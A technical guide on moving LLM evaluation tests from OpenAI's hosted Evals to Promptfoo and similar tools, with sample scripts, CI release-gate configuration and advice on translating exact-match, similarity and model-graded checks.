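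**A plain script.** For exact-match tests, a developer may not need a product at all. This Python script runs the help desk test using the same data file that hosted Evals accepted:

```python
import json, sys
from openai import OpenAI

client = OpenAI()
instructions = open("prompt.txt").read()
rows = [json.loads(line)["item"] for line in open("tickets.jsonl")]
passed = 0

for row in rows:
    answer = client.responses.create(
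        model="gpt-6-astra",
        instructions=instructions,
        input=row["ticket_text"],
    ).output_text
    if answer == row["correct_label"]:
        passed += 1
    else:
        print(row["ticket_text"], "->", answer)

print(passed, "of", len(rows), "passed")
sys.exit(0 if rows and passed == len(rows) else 1)
```

The last line blocks the release if any ticket gets the wrong label or if the file is empty, so zero tests can't count as a pass. OpenAI's Python library retries most temporary failures twice by default. If a request still fails, the script stops with an error, which also blocks the release. The script has no history, side-by-side comparison of models or results page. Adding these one at a time can turn a twenty-line script into a testing tool that only one person understands, so a team that wants more than one or two of them should probably switch to Promptfoo.

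| Option | Where test data and results stay | Software cost | Best for | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo, free version | The team's machines or CI | Free, MIT license | Developers comparing prompts and models | Limited sharing; OpenAI owns it |
| Promptfoo, paid versions | Promptfoo's cloud or the company's servers | By quote | Large teams that also want security tests | Price; OpenAI owns it |
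| Inspect | The team's machines | Free, MIT license | Agent tests and neutral comparisons | Tests are Python programs |
| openai/evals | The team's machines | Free | Teams that already use it | OpenAI recommends another tool |
| Microsoft Foundry graders | Local machine or Microsoft's cloud | Check with Microsoft | Existing Foundry customers | Future unclear after the Evals shutdown |
| Langfuse | Langfuse's cloud or the company's servers | Core features free if self-hosted | Human review and long histories | Someone must run the servers, or data goes to Langfuse |
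| LangSmith | LangChain's cloud | Check with LangChain | Agents built with LangChain | Another hosted service to depend on |
| Plain script | The team's machines or CI | Free | A few exact-match tests | No results page or history |

In every row, the test inputs also go to the provider of the model under test, unless the team runs the model itself.

### Which one to choose

The script is the best place to start for a small team with a few exact-match tests. It takes an afternoon and restores the release gate before the team has to agree on a product. Promptfoo's free version is the better choice if the team already plans to compare several models or add model graders. OpenAI's ownership of Promptfoo is a minor concern for exact-match tests, since they give the same result whoever owns the software.

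A company with human reviewers should look at Langfuse first, and self-host it if customer data has to stay in house. Promptfoo's paid version is worth getting a quote for if the company also wants regular security testing and is comfortable buying it from OpenAI. The reviewers should try the product before the developers choose it. If a reviewer, such as a lawyer, can't find last month's answers without help, the reviewers will soon be sharing spreadsheets by email instead. The developers can keep a simple release gate in CI, since human review and release testing don't have to use the same tool.

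A team testing agents should choose a tool based mostly on how it built them. Promptfoo has a worked example for the OpenAI Agents SDK, and LangSmith is the natural candidate for agents built with LangChain. Inspect suits a team that is choosing between OpenAI and a competitor and wants a tool that neither company owns. Before committing to a tool, the team should make its agent fail on purpose, for example by having it issue the same refund twice, and rule out any tool that can't be set up to detect the mistake.

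## Rebuilding one test in Promptfoo

OpenAI's help desk test is a good first test to move because it has only three tickets and one exact-match rule, so a team can quickly check whether the new version gives the right answers. The same steps work for three hundred tickets. The hosted version below follows OpenAI's guide *Working with evals*, which many customers probably used as a template for their own tests.

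### The hosted version

A developer began by sending OpenAI a description of the test data and a list of graders:

```json
{
  "name": "IT Ticket Categorization",
  "data_source_config": {
    "type": "custom",
    "include_sample_schema": true,
    "item_schema": {
      "type": "object",
      "required": ["ticket_text", "correct_label"],
      "properties": {
        "ticket_text": { "type": "string" },
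        "correct_label": { "type": "string" }
      }
    }
  },
  "testing_criteria": [
    {
      "type": "string_check",
      "operation": "eq",
      "input": "{{ sample.output_text }}",
      "reference": "{{ item.correct_label }}",
      "name": "Match output to human label"
    }
  ]
}
```

`data_source_config` is a schema, a description of what each test case must contain. Each test case here needs the text of a ticket and the label a person gave it. The `include_sample_schema` line lets graders refer to the model's answer, which OpenAI calls a sample.

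Graders are listed under `testing_criteria`. The grader here is a `string_check` with the operation `eq` ("equal"), which requires an exact match. The names in double braces are template variables, which OpenAI filled in for each test case. For the monitor ticket, `item.correct_label` became "Hardware" and `sample.output_text` became the model's answer.

There are no tickets, prompt or model in this request. OpenAI stored the eval and returned an ID for it. The developer then uploaded the tickets as a JSONL file, with lines like this:

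```json
{ "item": { "ticket_text": "My monitor won't turn on!", "correct_label": "Hardware" } }
```

OpenAI also returned an ID for the file. To start a run, the developer sent both IDs, a model name, and the prompt. The prompt had a developer message with the sorting instructions and a user message containing only `{{ item.ticket_text }}`.

The run was asynchronous, so the developer's program had to check for the result later or use a webhook. When the run finished, its status changed to "completed" and its counts were 3 total and 3 passed.

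Teams working from recovered code should check the field names. OpenAI's working example uses `ticket_text` and `correct_label` for the two fields, but the explanation underneath uses `ticket` and `category`. A developer who copied from both places could have a grader that refers to a field missing from the test data. The names in the test file are the ones to keep.

### The Promptfoo version

In Promptfoo the whole test fits in two text files. The first, `prompt.json`, has the prompt:

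```json
[
  {
    "role": "developer",
    "content": "Sort this IT support ticket into Hardware, Software or Other. Answer with one of those words and nothing else."
  },
  { "role": "user", "content": "{{ticket_text}}" }
]
```

These instructions are a shortened version of OpenAI's. A team moving a real test should copy its old prompt word for word, because if the prompt and the tool change together, nobody can tell which one caused a different result.

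The second file, `promptfooconfig.yaml`, has everything else:

```yaml
description: IT ticket categorization

prompts:
  - file://prompt.json

providers:
  - id: openai:responses:gpt-6-astra
    config:
      reasoning:
        effort: low

defaultTest:
  assert:
    - type: equals
      value: "{{correct_label}}"

tests:
  - vars:
      ticket_text: "My monitor won't turn on!"
      correct_label: Hardware
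  - vars:
      ticket_text: "I'm in vim and I can't quit!"
      correct_label: Software
  - vars:
      ticket_text: "Best restaurants in Cleveland?"
      correct_label: Other
```

In Promptfoo, a provider is the model or application under test. The assertion is under `defaultTest`, so it applies to all three hundred tickets but only has to be written once. `{{correct_label}}` needs quotation marks because YAML, the file's format, treats an opening brace as the start of a data structure.

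Promptfoo's guide to testing OpenAI's models, *OpenAI*, has a very similar example that sorts tickets into billing and technical. Its prompt is plain text in the configuration file, and Promptfoo sends plain text as a single user message. The help desk prompt had a separate developer message, so a list of messages in its own file copies it more closely. Customers' tickets often contain quotation marks and line breaks, which could break a JSON file, but Promptfoo's *Configuration* explains that the tool escapes them automatically when the prompt is valid JSON.

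The `equals` assertion does the same job as the old grader. According to Promptfoo's *Deterministic metrics*, it passes only if the output matches exactly, so "hardware" and "Hardware." both fail. The machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka considers labels like these the clearest case for exact matching, and he warns against loosening the rule after seeing the model's mistakes. If the ticket-routing software accepts "hardware" in lowercase, the team should decide whether to allow it before the first run. Graders that did anything other than check whether two texts were equal take more work to translate.

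A longer test set belongs in a separate file. Promptfoo accepts JSONL, but it expects each test case under `vars` and not under `item`, so the old file needs a small conversion:

```python
import json

with open("tickets.jsonl") as old, open("tests.jsonl", "w") as new:
    for line in old:
        item = json.loads(line)["item"]
        case = {key: item[key] for key in ("ticket_text", "correct_label")}
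        new.write(json.dumps({"vars": case}) + "\n")
```

The line `tests: file://tests.jsonl` then replaces the list of tickets in the configuration. Promptfoo can also load a CSV file, which suits a team whose support manager keeps the labels in a spreadsheet. With the assertion in `defaultTest`, the spreadsheet needs only two columns, `ticket_text` and `correct_label`.

### Where each part went

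| Hosted Evals | Promptfoo |
|---|---|
| `name` | `description` |
| `data_source_config` | No counterpart |
| `testing_criteria` | `assert` |
| `string_check` with `eq` | `equals` |
| `{{ item.ticket_text }}` | `{{ticket_text}}` |
| `{{ item.correct_label }}` | `{{correct_label}}` |
| `{{ sample.output_text }}` | Not needed; assertions check the output automatically |
| Uploaded JSONL file and its ID | `tests`, in the configuration or a local file |
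| `input_messages` | `prompts` |
| `model` | `id` under `providers` |
| `sampling_params` | `config` under the provider |
| Request to start a run | `promptfoo eval` |
| Queue, status checks and webhooks | No counterpart; the command waits for the tests to finish |
| `result_counts` | `stats` in the results file |
| `report_url` | `promptfoo view`, on the developer's own machine |

Losing the schema matters more than losing the queue. Promptfoo fills in templates with Nunjucks, a template language that normally replaces an unknown name with nothing. If someone misspells a field name as `ticket_txt` in one row, the model receives a blank ticket and Promptfoo grades the reply as usual. The conversion script above gives some protection because it stops with an error when a row lacks either field. A team that edits its tests by hand could run a similar check before each eval.

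The `view` command shows only the history stored on one computer, so a colleague elsewhere needs a copy of the results.

### Running the test

Promptfoo needs Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, in version 22.22 or later. The API key goes in an environment variable called `OPENAI_API_KEY`, not in the configuration, because Promptfoo warns that keys copied into the configuration can end up in exported results. These commands install the tool, check the configuration, run the test and open the results:

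```bash
npm install --save-dev --save-exact promptfoo
npx promptfoo validate config -c promptfooconfig.yaml
npx promptfoo eval -c promptfooconfig.yaml --no-cache -o results.json
npx promptfoo view
```

The first command also records the exact Promptfoo version in the project so that CI can install the same one. Many of Promptfoo's examples use `promptfoo@latest` instead, which could change the version used in a release check at any time.

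The `validate` command catches mistakes in the file's structure, such as a missing section, but not a wrong label. The `eval` command sends the three tickets to the model and should report three passes. If a ticket fails, it's worth reading the model's answer before changing anything, since "Hardware." with a period needs a different fix from "Software".

#### Why `--no-cache` matters

Promptfoo can save each answer and reuse it when the same request is made again. Saved answers last 14 days by default, according to Promptfoo's *Caching*. Promptfoo looks them up by the provider, the prompt, the provider's settings and, where they apply, the test variables. Changing any of these triggers a fresh request, so an edited prompt won't get the answer saved for the old one.

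Promptfoo's cache can return outdated answers after a change that Promptfoo doesn't detect. If OpenAI updated the model behind a name such as gpt-6-astra, the test would keep grading the old version's answers for up to two weeks. The problem is bigger for a team that tests its finished application through a web address, because the cache then uses the address and the request, and neither changes when a developer edits the prompt inside the application. The developer could break the prompt, deploy it to the test server, run the eval and get three passes because Promptfoo graded last week's answers.

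The `--no-cache` option prevents this. Promptfoo's *Reference* lists caching as on by default, but a table in the command-line documentation lists it as off, so it's simplest to include the option every time. The `store: false` setting only controls whether OpenAI keeps the response, so it doesn't replace `--no-cache`.

Caching helps while someone is writing assertions on a laptop, because Promptfoo can apply a new rule to saved answers without the expense of generating new ones. For a release check, the savings are too small to justify the risk. At Promptfoo's listed prices for GPT-6 Astra, running 300 tickets like those in OpenAI's sample run would cost about 20 cents, plus any reasoning before the model answers. GPT-6 Luna costs a hundredth as much per token.

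### Building the release gate

Promptfoo's *Command line* gives the exit codes that a CI system needs. The `eval` command returns 100 when tests fail or the pass rate is below a threshold, and 1 for any other error. The environment variable `PROMPTFOO_PASS_RATE_THRESHOLD` sets the threshold. With the default of 100%, one wrong ticket fails the job.

Another variable, `PROMPTFOO_FAILED_TEST_EXIT_CODE`, changes the exit code for failed tests from 100 to a different number. If it is set to zero, all the tests still run but failures no longer block the release, so a release pipeline should not use that setting.

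With three tickets, the threshold should stay at 100%. With three hundred, a team might accept 95%, which allows up to 15 wrong answers. Because the threshold applies to the total, those 15 could include every ticket about a stolen laptop. The team can put tickets that must always pass in their own configuration file and run it separately at 100%. A `threshold` set inside a single test case applies to the combined score of the assertions on that answer, not to the overall pass rate.

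#### Errors and missing tests

Like hosted Evals, Promptfoo counts errors separately from wrong answers. The developer Simon Willison ran a public set of questions about food stamps through Promptfoo and got 78 successes, 47 failures and 50 errors. Promptfoo reported a pass rate of 44.57% (78 of 175), so errors lower the rate just as failures do.

A formula in Promptfoo's *CI/CD Integration for LLM Evaluation and Security* leaves out errors and would give 62.4% on Willison's run. The guide's sample gate also counts only failures, so if every request ended in an error, it would print that all tests had passed. Normally Promptfoo's exit code would stop the job first, but developers sometimes ignore that code so that a later script can read the results. Anyone who copies the guide's gate should make it count errors too.

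Promptfoo's threshold can't detect missing tests either. If a bad merge removes 298 of 300 tickets and the model gets the other two right, the pass rate is 100%. A short script, `check_results.py`, covers both problems:

```python
import json, sys

EXPECTED = 3  # tickets x prompts x models
stats = json.load(open("results.json"))["results"]["stats"]
graded = stats["successes"] + stats["failures"]
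print(graded, "graded,", stats["errors"], "errors")

if stats["errors"] or graded != EXPECTED:
    sys.exit("Release blocked: errors or wrong number of tests")
```

The script requires an exact number, not a minimum, so a developer who adds or deletes a ticket has to change `EXPECTED` in the same commit, where a reviewer can see it. Adding a second model to the configuration doubles the number to six.

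#### The CI job

This file runs the test on GitHub Actions whenever someone proposes a change:

```yaml
name: Ticket eval
on: pull_request

jobs:
  ticket-eval:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    env:
      PROMPTFOO_PASS_RATE_THRESHOLD: "100"
    steps:
      - name: Get the code
        uses: actions/checkout@v4
      - name: Install Node.js
        uses: actions/setup-node@v4
        with:
          node-version: "24"
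      - name: Install Promptfoo
        run: npm ci
      - name: Run the eval
        env:
          OPENAI_API_KEY: ${{ secrets.OPENAI_API_KEY }}
        run: |
          set -e
          test -n "$OPENAI_API_KEY" || { echo "API key missing"; exit 1; }
          rm -f results.json report.html
          npx promptfoo validate config -c promptfooconfig.yaml
          npx promptfoo eval -c promptfooconfig.yaml --no-cache \
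            --tag git.sha="$GITHUB_SHA" -o results.json -o report.html
          python3 check_results.py
      - name: Keep the results
        if: always()
        uses: actions/upload-artifact@v4
        with:
          name: ticket-eval
          path: |
            results.json
            report.html
```

The `test -n` line stops the job if the API key is missing. The requests should fail without a key anyway, but "API key missing" is easier to understand than three authentication errors. GitHub doesn't normally give secrets to pull requests from forks, so their jobs will stop here until someone on the team runs the test.

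Promptfoo's sample job runs only when a prompt or the configuration changes. The job above has no such filter, because a developer could switch the application to another model without changing either file. The sample also restores cached answers from earlier builds and shares the results online. A gate that uses customer data should not do either.

The job saves its results even when the test fails, which is when people most need them. Promptfoo includes the configuration in `results.json` along with the outcome of each test, so the team keeps a record of the scoring rule. Many hosted Evals customers lost that record. The `--tag` option adds the ID of the code version. The second file, `report.html`, presents the results as a web page. Both files may contain customers' tickets, so the team should limit access to them. By default, GitHub deletes the files on the same schedule as its logs,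 so a company that has to show what it tested before a release should copy them somewhere more permanent.

A failed `ticket-eval` job blocks a merge only if someone with administrator access makes it a required check in the repository's settings. If the team releases from a separate deployment job in the same file, that job should have the line `needs: ticket-eval` so that it runs only after `ticket-eval` passes.

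The gate will also block releases when OpenAI's API is down. Promptfoo retries failed requests up to four times by default, and after that the team has to wait and rerun the job. Promptfoo can rerun just the tests that had errors, but a partial run wouldn't have enough results to pass `check_results.py`, so it's better to rerun the whole job.

Promptfoo also offers a ready-made GitHub action. According to Promptfoo's *Testing Prompts with GitHub Actions*, it compares results before and after a prompt change and posts them on the proposed change, which helps reviewers. The package directory Ecosyste.ms lists the inputs `fail-on-threshold`, which is empty by default, and `no-cache`. A team relying on the action to block releases should set both.

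### Planting a wrong label

It's best to check that the gate can stop a release before relying on it. To do this, you can change the Cleveland restaurant ticket's label from "Other" to "Hardware" on a separate branch and open a pull request on GitHub. The model should still answer "Other", so two of the three tickets pass, the pass rate is 66.7%, and Promptfoo exits with code 100. The job should show as failed, the results should still be available to download, and GitHub should block the merge.

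Changing a label to a wrong one is a better way to make the test fail on purpose than writing a bad prompt. A strong model may sort three easy tickets correctly even with a bad prompt, and those correct answers will fail the test if a label is wrong.

The same branch can be used for a few more faults, one at a time:

| Planted fault | Expected result |
|---|---|
| One wrong label | 2 pass and 1 fails; Promptfoo stops the job |
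| One ticket deleted | 2 of 2 pass; `check_results.py` stops the job |
| Misspelled model name | 3 errors; Promptfoo stops the job |
| Misspelled secret name in the CI file | The job stops before any test runs |

If the job still passes with a wrong label, it probably isn't receiving Promptfoo's exit code. One common cause is piping Promptfoo's output to another command, as in `promptfoo eval | tee log.txt`. The shell then normally returns the exit code of `tee`, which succeeded. Adding `set -o pipefail` fixes this.

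The job can also pass because the threshold is low. At 60%, two passes out of three are enough. With 300 tickets and a 95% threshold, a team would need to plant 16 wrong labels to make the job fail, assuming the model gets everything else right. Deleting the branch afterward keeps the wrong labels out of the real test set.

### Common mistakes

Old template names are the easiest thing to miss. If the prompt still has `{{ item.ticket_text }}`, Nunjucks finds no variable called `item` and leaves the ticket blank. The model may well answer "Other" to a blank ticket, in which case the restaurant ticket passes, the other two fail, and the model looks bad at sorting tickets. Opening a failed test in the results will show the prompt Promptfoo sent, with the ticket missing. A team with dozens of old prompts could keep the `item.` names by nesting each row under `item` inside `vars`, since Promptfoo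 accepts nested data, but the `sample.output_text` variable must still be removed.

The application may also still be fetching its prompt from a prompt object. If a developer copies the prompt's text into `prompt.json` for the test but leaves the application calling the old ID, the test passes using the copy even though the application depends on a stored prompt that OpenAI was due to remove on November 30. The test also doesn't check any fallback prompt the application may have. Loading the prompt from the same file in both the application and the test fixes this. Searching the code for `pmpt_`, the prefix of prompt IDs, should find the remaining calls.

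If the provider is just `openai:responses`, with no model name, Promptfoo uses gpt-6-sol without raising an error, so a team could end up testing a model its customers never use. Where OpenAI offers a dated snapshot of a model, using it in both the test and the application keeps the version the same between runs, though the answers can still vary.

Reasoning settings are harder to compare because OpenAI's examples differ. In the later version of its guide, OpenAI sets the reasoning effort to low in the JavaScript and Java code for the help desk run but leaves it out of the Python and curl code, so two teams that copied the same test in different languages could have run it with different settings. A team can check which settings it used in the saved record of an old run. If `sampling_params` is null, as it is in OpenAI's sample, the team used the model's defaults and should remove the `reasoning`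 lines from the configuration above.

For older models without reasoning, Promptfoo adds settings that the old run may not have had. It sets the temperature, which controls how much the answers vary, to 0 and limits the answer to 1,024 tokens. OpenAI's sample run used gpt-4.1 with no settings, so an exact copy of it in Promptfoo needs `omitDefaults: true` under the provider's `config`. Promptfoo sets no token limit for reasoning models, but a team that adds one should make it high, since reasoning counts toward it. If the limit is too low, the model can run out of tokens before it writes "Hardware", and the test records a wrong answer on a ticket the model might have sorted correctly.

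## Translating the graders

The help desk test was easy to move because it needed only an exact match, which works the same way in Promptfoo. OpenAI also let developers measure how similar two texts were, ask a model for a score or a label, and run their own Python code. Promptfoo has a similar option for each, but the same answer can pass in one tool and fail in the other.

| Hosted grader | Nearest Promptfoo assertion | Main difference |
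|---|---|---|
| `string_check` with `eq` or `ne` | `equals`, `not-equals` | None for ordinary text |
| `string_check` with `like` or `ilike` | `contains`, `icontains` | Promptfoo always searches the model's output |
| `text_similarity` with `fuzzy_match` | `levenshtein`, or Python code | Promptfoo counts edits instead of giving a score from 0 to 1 |
| `bleu`, `gleu`, `meteor` | Same names | Scores can differ between libraries |
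| `rouge_1`, `rouge_l` | `rouge-n`, `rouge-l` | Different rules for splitting text |
| `rouge_2` to `rouge_5` | Python code | No direct counterpart |
| `cosine` | `similar` | Same embedding model by default |
| `score_model` | `llm-rubric` | Different reply format and pass rule |
| `label_model` | `llm-rubric` | No fixed list of labels |
| `python` | `python` | The code runs without a sandbox |
| `multi` | Weighted assertions | OpenAI offered it only for fine-tuning |

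### String checks

OpenAI's *Graders* defines three string checks besides `eq`. `ne` passes anything except an exact match, `like` looks for the reference text somewhere in the input, and `ilike` does the same but ignores case. Old code may also contain `neq`, because OpenAI used both spellings in its guide. Promptfoo's assertions follow the same rules, so these verdicts apply to both tools when the correct label is "Hardware":

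| Model's answer | `eq` / `equals` | `ne` / `not-equals` | `like` / `contains` | `ilike` / `icontains` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `Hardware` | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| `Hardware.` | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| `Hardware` plus a space | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| `hardware` | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| `Not Hardware` | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

A stray period makes `eq` fail but `ne` pass. If a team used `ne` to check that a support bot never answers with just "No", the answer "No." would pass. The last row shows why `contains` is a poor choice for labels.

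If the application strips spaces from an answer before using it, the test can do the same with `transform: output.trim()` under the assertion.

Trailing spaces in the test data can also change a verdict during the move. If a row in the old JSONL file had the label "Hardware " with a space at the end, `eq` failed every correct answer to that ticket. YAML drops trailing spaces from unquoted text, so the same row may start to pass once someone types it into the Promptfoo configuration. The new verdict is better, but the change can look like an improvement in the model.

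The right replacement for `like` depends on which text the old grader searched. OpenAI let developers put the model's answer in either `input` or `reference`. A developer could have put "Hardware, Software, Other" in `input` and the answer in `reference` to check that the answer was on the list. Promptfoo's `contains` looks for the expected text inside the answer, so it would fail an answer of "Hardware". The closest replacement is a line of Python such as `output in ["Hardware", "Software", "Other"]`, which is stricter than the old check because it would reject "ware".

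Teams moving to Microsoft Foundry have a different problem with `like`. Microsoft describes it as pattern matching with wildcards, but its older page, *Azure OpenAI graders*, describes it as "contains", as OpenAI does. "Contains" is probably right, but a team whose reference text includes a character such as `*` or `%` should test it.

Accented letters occasionally cause mismatches too, because a computer can store "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by a separate accent. The two look identical on screen, but Promptfoo treats them as different unless the assertion has `normalizeUnicode: true`. OpenAI didn't document how its string checks handled this, so a team should turn the option on only if its saved verdicts show a need for it.

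### Tool calls

Some teams used string checks to grade a model's tool calls. In OpenAI's example, one grader compares the tool's name and another compares its arguments as text. OpenAI warned that the argument grader is too strict, because it fails a model that writes `1` where the reference has `1.0`.

Promptfoo's `trajectory:tool-args-match` avoids that problem by comparing the arguments as data, but it needs a record of the agent's steps. The `tool-call-f1` assertion doesn't need that record because it reads the calls from the model's output. It checks only which tools the model called, not how many times, so an agent that issues the same refund twice would get a perfect score. To catch this, a team can use `trajectory:tool-used` with `min: 1` and `max: 1`.

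### Text similarity

OpenAI's similarity graders compared the model's answer with a reference answer and gave a score, normally between 0 and 1. Most measured how much text the two answers shared.

- **Fuzzy match** compares characters, so it tolerates typos.
- **BLEU** measures how many of the answer's words and phrases appear in the reference. Researchers designed it for machine translation. It penalizes answers that are too short.
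- **GLEU** is a version of BLEU for single sentences. It also measures how much of the reference appears in the answer, and keeps the lower of the two figures.
- **METEOR** also matches word stems and synonyms, so "running" can match "run". It takes off points when the matching words are in a different order.
- **ROUGE** comes from research on summaries and focuses on how much of the reference the answer covers. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighboring words, and so on up to five. ROUGE-L looks for the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between.
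- **Cosine similarity** compares meaning using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model produces to represent a text.

ROUGE-1 is the easiest to work out by hand. Promptfoo's documentation has an example with the reference "the quick brown fox" and the answer "the very quick brown fox". Four words match. The answer has five words and the reference has four, so:

```text
precision = matches / words in answer    = 4/5 = 0.80
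recall    = matches / words in reference = 4/4 = 1.00
F1        = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.89
```

The F1 score combines precision and recall, and it's the figure Promptfoo reports. The standard formulas for the other measures give very different scores for the same two phrases:

| Measure | Score | Result with a threshold of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| METEOR | 0.91 | Pass |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.89 | Pass |
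| ROUGE-L | 0.89 | Pass |
| Fuzzy match (RapidFuzz's basic ratio) | 0.88 | Pass |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.57 | Fail |
| GLEU | 0.50 | Fail |
| BLEU | 0 or 0.53 | Fail |

BLEU has two scores here, one without smoothing and one with it. BLEU multiplies the match rates for runs of one, two, three and four words. The two phrases share no run of four words, so the score without smoothing is zero. Many libraries avoid this by smoothing, which adds a small amount to the counts, and one common method gives 0.53. With a threshold of 0.5, whether this answer passes would depend on the smoothing.

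Cosine similarity measures the angle between two embeddings:

```text
cosine(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)
```

The top part multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results. The bottom part treats each list as an arrow and multiplies the lengths of the two arrows. If one text had the embedding (3, 4) and another had (4, 3), the top would be 3×4 + 4×3 = 24. Both arrows have length 5, so the similarity would be 24/(5×5), or 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

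### Why old thresholds don't carry over

A threshold of 0.8 makes sense only for the exact method that produced the scores. OpenAI warns in its migration guide that similarity scores may differ in another system.

How a library splits text into words can change a verdict. Promptfoo calculates ROUGE in JavaScript and maintains a library for it, *js-rouge*. A copy of that library in the Chromium repository has a rule that splits "cannot" into "can" and "not". Google's Python library, `rouge-score`, keeps "cannot" as one word. OpenAI made `rouge-score` available to Python graders and may also have used it for its own ROUGE grader.

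Suppose the reference is "You cannot return opened software" and the model answers "You can return opened software". If "cannot" counts as one word, four of the five words match and the score is 0.80. If it counts as two, five words match and the score is 0.91. With a threshold of 0.85, the answer fails under the first rule and passes under the second, even though it contradicts the policy.

Two tools can also use the same name for different calculations. Promptfoo's `rouge-l` compares the texts sentence by sentence, so changing the order of whole sentences doesn't lower the score. It gives "the cat sat. a dog ran." a score of 1.00 when the reference is "a dog ran. the cat sat." Ordinary ROUGE-L treats each text as one sequence of words and would give 0.50. OpenAI's guide doesn't specify which version its grader used.

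Fuzzy match is the easiest grader to get badly wrong. Promptfoo's `levenshtein` counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, so a lower number is better. If a team copies over `threshold: 0.8`, even one change fails, and the test becomes an exact match. A threshold of 5, as in Promptfoo's "hello world" sample, is too loose for short labels. Turning "Software" into "Hardware" takes only four changes, so the wrong label would pass. It's better to use RapidFuzz, the library behind OpenAI's fuzzy match, in a Python assertion. RapidFuzz has several scoring functions and OpenAI didn't say which one it used, so the team should try them on saved answers.

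Cosine scores should change the least. OpenAI used `text-embedding-3-large`, which is also Promptfoo's default and isn't on OpenAI's November list of upcoming shutdowns. A team should still name the model in the assertion so that a later change to the default can't affect the scores. The old threshold doesn't apply to a different embedding model, because one model may score most unrelated sentences at 0.2 and another at 0.7.

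The old threshold may not be what the code suggests. In the forum thread *OpenAI eval API*, a developer had set `passing_grade` to 0.8 on a cosine grader, and someone replied that the correct name was `pass_threshold`. Anyone with similar code can check the saved scores to find the actual cutoff. If the new test omits the threshold, Promptfoo uses 0.5 for BLEU, GLEU and METEOR, or 0.75 for ROUGE and `similar`, and the test could become looser without anyone noticing. Every METEOR check also fails with a score of 0 until someone installs the extra package `natural`.

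To set a new threshold, a team can score its saved answers again without calling the model that wrote them. Promptfoo has a provider called `echo` that simply returns the prompt:

```yaml
prompts:
  - "{{old_output}}"

providers:
  - echo

defaultTest:
  assert:
    - type: rouge-n
      value: "{{reference}}"
      threshold: 0.75

tests: file://saved_outputs.jsonl
```

Each row of the file needs an old answer and its reference under `vars`. If the hosted grader passed 270 of 300 answers, the team can look for a threshold that passes nearly the same 270 and then read the answers for which the two tools' results differ. Because both tools grade the same answers, any difference in results comes from the grader.

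This work is unnecessary if the test doesn't need a similarity score. hamel.dev's *Are similarity metrics (BERTScore, ROUGE, etc.) useful for evaluating LLM outputs?* (2025) argues that most AI applications don't benefit from them and recommends pass/fail checks for specific mistakes. Its example is a real estate assistant that suggests unavailable viewings, which a similarity score wouldn't catch. Likewise, if the important fact in the refund example above is "30 days", checking for "30 days" is simpler and more reliable than any of these measures. Similarity scores are more useful for translations and summaries, where a good answer should share much of its wording with the reference.

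### Model graders

In Promptfoo, `llm-rubric` can replace both the score grader (`score_model`) and the label grader (`label_model`), but the two need different instructions.

#### Scores

The developer wrote the messages for the judge and could set a pass threshold and a score range, which was 0 to 1 by default. OpenAI required the judge to reply with a number called `result` and a list of reasoning steps, each with a description and a conclusion. OpenAI clipped scores to the range and recorded 0 if the reply wasn't a number.

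In Promptfoo, the judge returns a `reason`, a `score` from 0 to 1 and a true-or-false `pass` value. According to Promptfoo's *LLM Rubric*, `pass` decides the result when no threshold is set, so an answer that scores 0 can still pass if the judge returns `pass: true`. With a threshold, the score must reach it and `pass` must not be false. If the judge leaves out `pass`, only the score counts.

This last rule is closest to hosted Evals, so a good way to move a score grader is to ask the judge for only a reason and a score:

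```yaml
defaultTest:
  options:
    provider: openai:gpt-6-sol
    rubricPrompt: |
      [
        {
          "role": "system",
          "content": "Compare the answer with the reference. Score 1 for an exact match, 0.5 for a similar meaning and 0 otherwise. Reply only with JSON: {\"reason\": \"...\", \"score\": number}"
        },
        {
          "role": "user",
          "content": "Reference: {{reference_answer}}\nAnswer: {{output}}"
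        }
      ]
  assert:
    - type: llm-rubric
      value: Agrees with the reference answer
      threshold: 0.5
```

This is a shortened version of the sample grader in OpenAI's guide. `rubricPrompt` replaces Promptfoo's own instructions to the judge, so a team can keep its old wording. Here, the `value` line is only a note for human readers, because the prompt doesn't include `{{rubric}}`.

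Old instructions may mention `result` or `steps` by name, as OpenAI recommended. The team should change those names to `score` and `reason`. If the judge returns only a `result`, Promptfoo finds neither a score nor a verdict and marks the test as failed.

Graders that use a range other than 0 to 1 need converting. A threshold of 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 becomes (5 − 1) / (7 − 1), or about 0.67. The judge's instructions should give the new score for each level of quality rather than leave the conversion to the judge.

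Under the old rule for replies that weren't numbers, a broken reply would get 0 on a scale from −1 to 1 and pass if the threshold was 0, even though the answer was never really graded. Promptfoo treats a reply with no usable score or verdict as a failure, so a few old passes may turn into failures.

Even with the same judge and instructions, scores may shift because the reply formats differ. OpenAI's format puts the score before the reasoning steps, so in hosted Evals a judge model without built-in reasoning would have chosen the score before explaining it, if it wrote its reply in that order. Promptfoo's format puts the reason first. This is probably an improvement, but the change is another reason to recheck the threshold.

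#### Labels

For a label grader, OpenAI required a list of labels and a list of passing labels. Microsoft's version of the grader has an example that classifies text as positive, neutral or negative and passes the first two. In Promptfoo, the rubric can include the same rule:

```yaml
- type: llm-rubric
  value: |
    Classify the tone of the reply as positive, neutral or negative.
    Begin the reason with the label.
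    Return pass=true and score=1 for positive or neutral.
    Return pass=false and score=0 for negative.
```

The label is now only a word in the judge's explanation. Promptfoo doesn't prevent the judge from returning a label the team didn't define, such as "mixed", and a team that counts labels will have to extract them from the text. It could instead use a separate assertion for each label and name each one with the `metric` setting.

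#### Choosing the judge

Promptfoo picks a default judge based on which API keys it finds, so two developers with different keys could grade the same answers with different models. Its documentation also lists two different defaults for OpenAI keys, gpt-5 in *LLM Rubric* and GPT-6 Sol in *Model-graded metrics*. OpenAI plans to shut down gpt-5 on December 11, so every model-graded test could break that day for a team whose Promptfoo version still defaults to it. Naming the judge in the configuration avoids this.

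The judge should go under `defaultTest.options.provider`, as in the example above. A similar setting, `defaultTest.provider`, specifies the model under test. If the configuration doesn't name a judge, Promptfoo also uses that model as the judge, so the model grades its own answers.

### The old grader models are going away

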